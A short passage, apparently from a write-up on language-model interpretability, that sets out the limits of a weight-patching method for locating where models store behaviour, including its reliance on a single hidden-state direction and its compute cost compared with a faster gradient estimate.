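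Weight patching can only find differences between two models, so if both store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, exchanging their weights won't reveal where. The method's score also depends on a single direction in the hidden state, and only six of the instruction tasks the researchers considered had a direction reliable enough to use. They did not apply it to stored facts or to localising failures in code.

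Compute time is another obstacle. Testing every MLP neuron took about 25 hours in a 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days in a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient estimate took less than half a minute in both, but it identified only 80% of the thousand most important neurons in the smaller model and 49% in the larger.
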